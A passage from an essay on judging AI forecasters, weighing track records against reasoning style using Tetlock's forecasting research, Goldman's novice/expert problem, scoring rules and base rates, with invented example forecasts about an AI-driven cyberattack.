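Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, made a wider comparison of forecasts with 18 months of progress, and the results were less balanced. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, and mostly only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he says his own forecasts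 were too slow as well.

He calls the company leaders' error small and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. That reading is generous, because 18 months is three times as long as six. The leaders may still have been closer than people who expected the same thing to take five years.

### Outcome forecasts remain almost untested

Nearly all of these results are about capabilities. The closest thing to a test of a forecast about danger was a question in the survey on 2025 about whether OpenAI would raise, from medium to high, its rating of the risk that its models could help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. But the rating describes what a model could help someone do, so it can rise without an attack occurring.

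The largest disagreements are about catastrophes, and years without one do little to settle them. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and the median expert gave 0.35%. These forecasts imply a 99.99% and a 99.65% chance of no such catastrophe, so if none occurs, someone who initially thought each group equally likely to have the better estimate should favour the superforecasters by only 50.1% to 49.9%. Even if none occurs by 2100, for which the median estimates were 2.13% and 12%, that person should favour the superforecasters by only 53% to 47%.

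Forecasts of smaller harms could provide an earlier test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panel members also forecast financial losses from cybercrime, the chance of a less deadly AI disaster, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Cybercrime losses change every year, so researchers can learn fairly soon whether people who expect AI to do great harm predict its earlier harms better or worse than others do.

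## The case for judging AI optimists and pessimists by their reasoning

Nobody will be able to score most forecasts about the effects of AI for years, but voters, investors and ministers have to decide now whose warnings and assurances to take seriously. Tetlock's results suggest a way to choose, which rests on four premises:

1. Among political experts, thinking style predicted accuracy, and the direction of their beliefs did not.
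2. Forecasting AI is similar enough to forecasting politics for the same to be true of people who forecast AI.
3. Readers can recognize a forecaster's thinking style.
4. Once readers know a forecaster's style, knowing whether she is an optimist or a pessimist tells them nothing more.

If all four claims are true, people should decide which forecasters to trust about AI by how those forecasters reason, whatever they conclude. If some of the claims are only partly true, reasoning style may still help people decide, but less.

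### Judging a person when you can't judge the argument

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes the novice/2-expert problem, in which a layperson hears two apparent experts contradict each other and doesn't know enough to settle the dispute. Anyone can check the experts' exoteric claims, such as the date a company released a model. But much of what they say is esoteric, meaning that only specialists can check it, such as a claim that a training method teaches AI systems to hide their goals.

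Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. The direct way is to check that the premises are true and support the conclusion. The indirect way is to infer from how an expert argues that she probably knows more than her opponent. For example, a listener can notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, without knowing whether the answers are correct.

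Judging forecasters by their thinking style is also indirect, so it is mainly useful to people who can't assess the arguments themselves. Someone who can assess an argument should judge it the same way whether an open-minded forecaster or a dogmatist makes it. For example, an engineer who finds a mistake in an open-minded forecaster's calculation should reject the calculation.

Besides the experts' arguments, Goldman lists four kinds of evidence that a novice can use: whether other experts agree, how people who evaluate experts assess them (including their credentials), whether the experts have interests or biases, and what their track records are. He thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Today only people with special training can tell whether it is correct, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look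 up and see. If someone repeatedly gets predictions like this right, novices can infer that she knows something they don't.

Scored forecasts give novices this kind of evidence. Thinking style is a substitute for when forecasters have no relevant record.

### How much the political evidence can support

The premise about political experts is a little too strong. Tetlock's study could have missed a modest difference in accuracy between left and right, and the later tournament found only a weak link between open-mindedness and accuracy. If the correlation between thinking style and accuracy is 0.15, about the lowest value consistent with Tetlock's study, then the expert with the better style will be the more accurate one in about 55% of pairs.

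The argument can still hold despite this objection, because it requires only that style be a better guide than belief. But a reader who is right 55% of the time is still wrong nearly half the time, so style should decide between forecasters only when there is little other evidence.

### From political forecasts to AI forecasts

Most of Tetlock's questions covered one to five years, while many disagreements about AI concern the next several decades. The best evidence on longer forecasts comes from a small side project. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders, including secessions. He and his colleagues scored the answers after the last 25-year period ended in 2022.

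| | Nuclear proliferation | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Increase in error for each extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists were better than others at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting border changes. Accuracy also fell much faster with time for border changes, where extending a forecast from 5 years to 25 added about 0.10 to the Brier score, compared with about 0.04 for proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that proliferation may be more predictable because the engineering needed for a bomb follows from well-understood science, while political scientists know much less about what makes a country break up.

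Some questions about AI may be more like the proliferation questions. Data centres and chip factories take years to build, so the computing power available in three years is partly visible today. Questions about whether governments will control dangerous systems, or whether AI will make people better off, seem closer to the border questions. If so, a good record of forecasting AI capabilities may be weak evidence that someone can foresee the consequences.

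Tetlock didn't have the resources to measure thinking style in this project. It was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who judged roughly one country per minute. So it shows that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead with skill, but not that foxes do it better than hedgehogs.

It did examine one feature of good reasoning, which is whether people understand how risk builds up over time. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is:

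1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1% risk each year compounds to a 63% risk over a century. Most forecasters who saw a substantial risk in the first five years didn't raise their estimates enough for later years. Proliferation specialists seemed to come closest to the compounding formula, which would be consistent with a link between good reasoning and long-range accuracy. But specialists overall weren't significantly closer to it than other forecasters.

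Readers can use this formula to question AI forecasts. Suppose someone gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2026 and 2030, and a 6% chance by 2100. If the risk stayed constant, the chance by 2100 would be about 54%. The forecaster should be able to explain why she expects the danger to pass so quickly. One good reason might be that the first powerful systems will settle whether AI is controllable.

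A lack of feedback is also a problem. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to threats to human survival, because scores arrive slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that reveal much about the long run. Political forecasters who think like foxes can learn from their mistakes within a year or two, but someone who forecasts the effects of superhuman AI may get no such feedback, even if she is willing to learn from it.

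Skill also doesn't transfer easily between subjects. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock says calibration training in one field has only modest benefits in another, so people should practise on the kind of judgment they care about. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions, and they underestimated AI progress more than the AI experts did.

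One reply is that researchers can create faster feedback. Karger and colleagues propose combining early-warning questions, which have answers within a few years, with reciprocal scoring. They randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. The teams can learn within days how close they came to that median, even if the question is about 2100.

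Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what other good forecasters think, which helps only if those forecasters are roughly right. If two teams are scored against each other and both say 1% when the true chance of a catastrophe is 10%, both get perfect scores. The method therefore depends on choosing people who are good at this kind of forecast, and their skill on other questions may not transfer to it.

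A more modest reply is that willingness to consider counter-evidence should help at least a little on any subject. This is plausible, but the benefit may be small. If the correlation between reasoning style and accuracy is half as strong for AI as the 0.15 assumed for politics, the better reasoner of two forecasters will be the more accurate one about 52% of the time.

### Whether novices can recognize good reasoning

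Software and human readers can both get some information about forecasters' accuracy from their written explanations, but human readers give too much credit to long ones. Goldman warns of a similar mistake in debates. A quick, smooth answer may show that an expert has already thought about the objection, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound just as fluent.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) agrees that Goldman's kinds of evidence are relevant and that people use them, but argues that in lasting disputes, novices need expert knowledge to use them well. An industry spokesperson who denies climate change may out-argue a climate scientist, and each side can accuse the other of groupthink or of being motivated by money. A novice who tries to decide between them is judging matters beyond her competence, like a physicist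 making pronouncements about virology. Levy thinks people can use such evidence only to extend the trust they already have, so those who started by trusting the wrong people will go further wrong.

He also doubts that track records help in these disputes, because experts can disagree about the past as well as the future. Some researchers have linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, while others find that overall death rates tend to fall during recessions. If experts can't agree on whether a recession caused deaths, a novice can't easily tell which of them predicted its effects correctly. Disputes about whether AI has made workers better or worse off could be just as hard to settle.

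This objection applies strongly to general impressions of who argues better, but less to signs that anyone can check. A reader needs no knowledge of machine learning to see whether a forecaster gave a probability and a date, or changed her estimate after an event that she had said would change it. Tetlock and colleagues quote a forecaster's 1997 explanation that many countries could build a bomb but that "powerful forces deter them". The forecaster made exceptions for India and Pakistan, judged close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and for North Korea, judged five to ten years away. All three tested weapons within ten years. Even a novice who couldn't judge the explanation in 1997 could have seen that it named specific countries and dates, so events could prove it wrong. The researchers chose this example in hindsight, so it only illustrates what to look for.

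Forecasters can still dismiss a bad result as irrelevant. Collins reports that some of Tetlock's experts began the study confident in their abilities and ended it sounding like radical sceptics about forecasting. To prevent such dismissals, Tetlock and colleagues want rival schools to make "reputational bets", stating in advance how likely each result is and how far it would change their minds. If one school gives a result a 50% chance, the other gives it 10%, and it happens, the odds on the first school's view should rise fivefold. Even a novice can hold both schools to this.

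A reader's own opinions can also distort her judgment of style, because people she agrees with are likely to seem more reasonable. It may help to look for concessions that could annoy the writer's allies. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarizing a talk by Tetlock, remarks that hedgehogs annoy only their political opponents, while foxes annoy people across the spectrum. An AI optimist who tells other optimists that a popular benchmark is misleading risks annoying them, so her criticism is better evidence of open-mindedness than a general remark that nobody can be certain.

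### When a forecaster's camp still matters

Even if style is a good guide, a single informative result can outweigh what a reader could learn from it, because events can show that one camp understood the subject better. Suppose the more open-minded of two forecasters is the better guide 55% of the time, so the odds on her are about 1.2 to 1. An AI system then reaches a level that she had given a 20% chance and her rival 40%. If we treat the two forecasters as rival theories, Bayes' rule halves her odds to about 0.6 to 1, and the chance that she is the better guide falls to 38%.

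This is the best objection to ignoring a forecaster's camp, and it holds for capability forecasts. People who expected faster progress on AI benchmarks in 2022 have earned some credit, though less than the number of benchmarks suggests, because the results had common causes. But a hopeful person and a frightened person who both expected fast progress earned the same credit, so these results don't show whether AI optimists or pessimists are better at predicting whether AI will do good or harm.

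The long-range project shows how fragile such credit can be. In 1997, Tetlock asked his 34 forecasters whether nuclear deterrence was fragile or robust, and how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Those who considered deterrence robust gave lower probabilities, and by 2022 they had better scores, with a correlation of 0.51. This belief, which directly concerned the subject of the forecast, was much more strongly related to accuracy than left-right politics was in the main study. But the scores all depended on one outcome, that nobody had used a nuclear weapon.

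Proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, compared with 18% for other forecasters. The specialists' average Brier score on the 10-year and 25-year forecasts was 0.01, against 0.06 for the others (lower is better). This gap is weak evidence of better judgment, because 25 years of peace was almost as likely on the others' estimate (82%) as on the specialists' (89%). Someone who started with no opinion about which group understood the risk better should now be only 52% sure that it was the specialists. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the result, giving the specialists 0.85 and the others 0.73. The actual risk also remains unknown, since even a 5% risk each year would have left a 28% chance of 25 years without a war.

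The size of a camp is weaker evidence than it looks, because its members may not have reached their views independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond his opinion, however many of them there are. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, if she is as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. But if she would agree 80% of the time when he is right and only 40% of the time when he is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds that he is right.

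People's opinions about AI may partly depend on one another. In its 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute found that one of the most informative questions for both the sceptics and the concerned participants was whether their peers would change their minds. Learning from colleagues is often sensible, but the opinions of a thousand people convinced by the same few essays are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions.

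Optimists and pessimists can also have different interests. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The leader of an AI company has a similar reason to say that AI will soon be powerful and beneficial. Readers should allow for this, but they can do so by asking who pays the forecaster, without distrusting every optimist.

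So the premise that we learn nothing more from knowing a forecaster's camp is too strong for questions about the speed of AI progress. It is easier to defend for questions about whether AI will do good or harm, because events have hardly tested either side's predictions.

### Why a confident number isn't a sign of dogmatism

Judging people by their style of reasoning would fail if readers took every probability near 0% or 100% as a sign of a closed mind. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Tetlock imagines that a president's advisers each give a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. If they all have the same information, the president should also conclude about 70%. But if one used satellite images, another informants and a third intercepted messages, the president should conclude that the probability is higher than 70%.

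Suppose the president started at 50% and the three pieces of evidence are independent. Each adviser's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so all three together raise the odds to about 12.7 to 1, or 93%, which is higher than any of the advisers would have gone alone. In a master class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said a formula that makes combined forecasts more extreme was one of the four big reasons the Good Judgment Project succeeded. A forecaster who combines many independent sources can reach an extreme probability in the same way.

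Two people can also reach the same probability by opposite reasoning. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who each give an 18% chance that North Korea will become a nuclear power within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, only a 20% chance of getting the bomb. If the regime is still stable five years later, the first should raise her forecast a lot and the second only slightly.

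One person might give a 1% chance of AI catastrophe because she thinks powerful AI is centuries away, and another because she thinks it is close but easy to control. Readers who know the reasons can tell what events should change each person's mind. If those events happen and someone doesn't change her mind, readers have better evidence that she is dogmatic.

### Whether the standard favours sceptics of catastrophe

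Some parts of the fox's style don't obviously favour any conclusion. Anyone can look for counter-evidence, say what would change her mind, and change it. But good forecasters also rely on base rates, and the sceptics in the institute's 2023 project distrusted arguments with many steps. Both habits tend to lower the probability people assign to events that have never happened. If readers treat these habits as marks of good reasoning, they may decide before considering the arguments that AI won't cause a catastrophe.

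Base rates favour sceptics less than they appear to, because the answer depends on which past cases a forecaster counts. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of something that has never happened. If it hasn't happened in the past *n* years, the chance that it will happen in the next *m* years is:

*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI research is about 70 years old, and 2100 is 74 years away. Counting only those 70 years gives a 51% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 (74 ÷ 145). Counting the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed gives about 0.02%. Neither estimate deserves much trust, since AI was too weak to be dangerous for most of the 70 years and didn't exist for nearly all of the 300,000. A forecaster who cites a base rate is therefore judging what AI resembles, and she should defend that judgment.

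The way tournaments select good forecasters may also favour people who dismiss rare dangers. Suppose each of many possible disasters has a 3% chance of happening. Someone who always says 3% has an expected Brier score of 0.0291. Someone who always says 0.1% underestimates the danger thirtyfold, but their expected score is 0.0299, which is less than 3% worse. Tournament scores could easily fail to distinguish the two.

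Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend logarithmic scoring for extreme risks. The penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. In this example, the expected penalty is 0.135 for the person who says 3% and 0.208, or about 55% more, for the one who says 0.1%. They also ask whether the best forecasters might be adapted to ordinary events and more likely to miss rare, extreme ones. If so, reasoning like the people with the best track records could be a mistake on the highest-stakes questions.

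Defenders of the standard reply that long arguments about the future have often failed. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader compares them with arguments in academic philosophy, which often have plausible premises and convince their authors but not other philosophers. He says that if an argument for catastrophe doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records, this is strong evidence against it. He also thinks people who work on AI safety have more reason to be biased, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters would lose little by changing their minds.

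The comparison with philosophy is reasonable, but nobody in the discussion counted how often long arguments fail. The institute lists how trust in such arguments relates to forecasting accuracy as a question for future research. The superforecasters' doubts are also weaker evidence than the comment suggests, because their records come mostly from short-range questions about familiar kinds of events.

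People who distrust long arguments from AI pessimists should also distrust them from optimists. For example, a prediction that AI will end poverty by 2050 might require AI to automate most work, companies to lower prices, governments to share the gains, and poor countries to get access. If each step has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four is 41%. Distrust of long arguments therefore lowers the probability of unprecedented good outcomes too, and favours the expectation that nothing dramatic will happen.

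Readers can reduce this bias by judging forecasters only on the more neutral habits, such as answering the best objections and changing their minds when events go against them. They can then treat the choice of base rate and the number of steps as part of the argument about AI, which people who know the subject have to assess.

### Four statements about AI

The invented statements below answer the same question: will AI systems carry out a cyberattack that causes more than $10 billion in damage by the end of 2030?

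| Forecaster | Statement |
|---|---|
| Anna, dogmatic optimist | "It won't happen. People panic about every new technology, and defenders always catch up. The doomsayers don't understand software." |
| Ben, open-minded optimist | "I'd say 10%. Very few attacks have ever cost that much, and defenders have AI too, though many companies are slow to fix flaws. If AI attacks cost more than $1 billion in 2028, I'll go up to 30%." |
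| Clara, dogmatic pessimist | "It's certain. AI will break into everything we have built, and anyone who denies it is protecting the companies." |
| David, open-minded pessimist | "I'd say 60%. AI finds flaws faster than companies can fix them. But most criminals want a ransom, not destruction. If AI attacks cost less than $1 billion in 2028, I'll go down to 25%." |

A reader who knows nothing about cybersecurity can see that Anna and Clara dismiss their opponents' motives or knowledge and don't say what would change their minds. This is a reason to give their certainty little weight, but not evidence that they are wrong. Ben thinks Anna's prediction is 90% likely to come true.

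The next table shows their expected Brier scores if the true chance of such an attack is 10%, 40% or 70%, treating Anna's forecast as 0% and Clara's as 100%.

| Forecaster | True chance 10% | True chance 40% | True chance 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (0%) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Ben (10%) | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Clara (100%) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| David (60%) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Reasoning style is a good guide when choosing between two optimists or two pessimists. Ben does better than Anna unless the true chance is below 5%, and David does better than Clara unless it is above 80%. Style is less reliable for comparing an optimist with a pessimist. Clara does better than Ben if the true chance is above 55%, even though he reasons more carefully.

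Style doesn't help a reader choose between Ben and David. A reader who can't assess their arguments could average their forecasts to get 35%, then wait for the damage figures for 2028. Each has promised to move towards the other's forecast if those figures count against his view. If either breaks his promise without a good explanation, the reader will have learned that he was less open-minded than he sounded.

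A long enough record of scored forecasts on similar questions should override these impressions. If Anna has ruled out 100 such attacks and only one happened, her blunt certainty is close to justified. If Clara has repeatedly been certain of attacks that most other forecasters thought unlikely, and nearly all of them happened, readers should take her seriously despite her manner. Her record has to include false alarms as well as successes. Accurate forecasts of AI benchmark results wouldn't be enough for either of them, because an AI system's test results don't show how much damage attackers will do with it.

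Ben's record could also reveal a bias despite his careful explanations. Suppose he gave a 10% chance to each of ten attacks, and three happened. That isn't strong evidence against him, because if the attacks were independent and each had a 10% chance, three or more would happen about 7% of the time. But if he gave a 10% chance to each of 50 attacks and 15 happened, the chance of at least that many would be less than one in 10,000 under the same assumptions, and readers should raise his future estimates however reasonable they sound.
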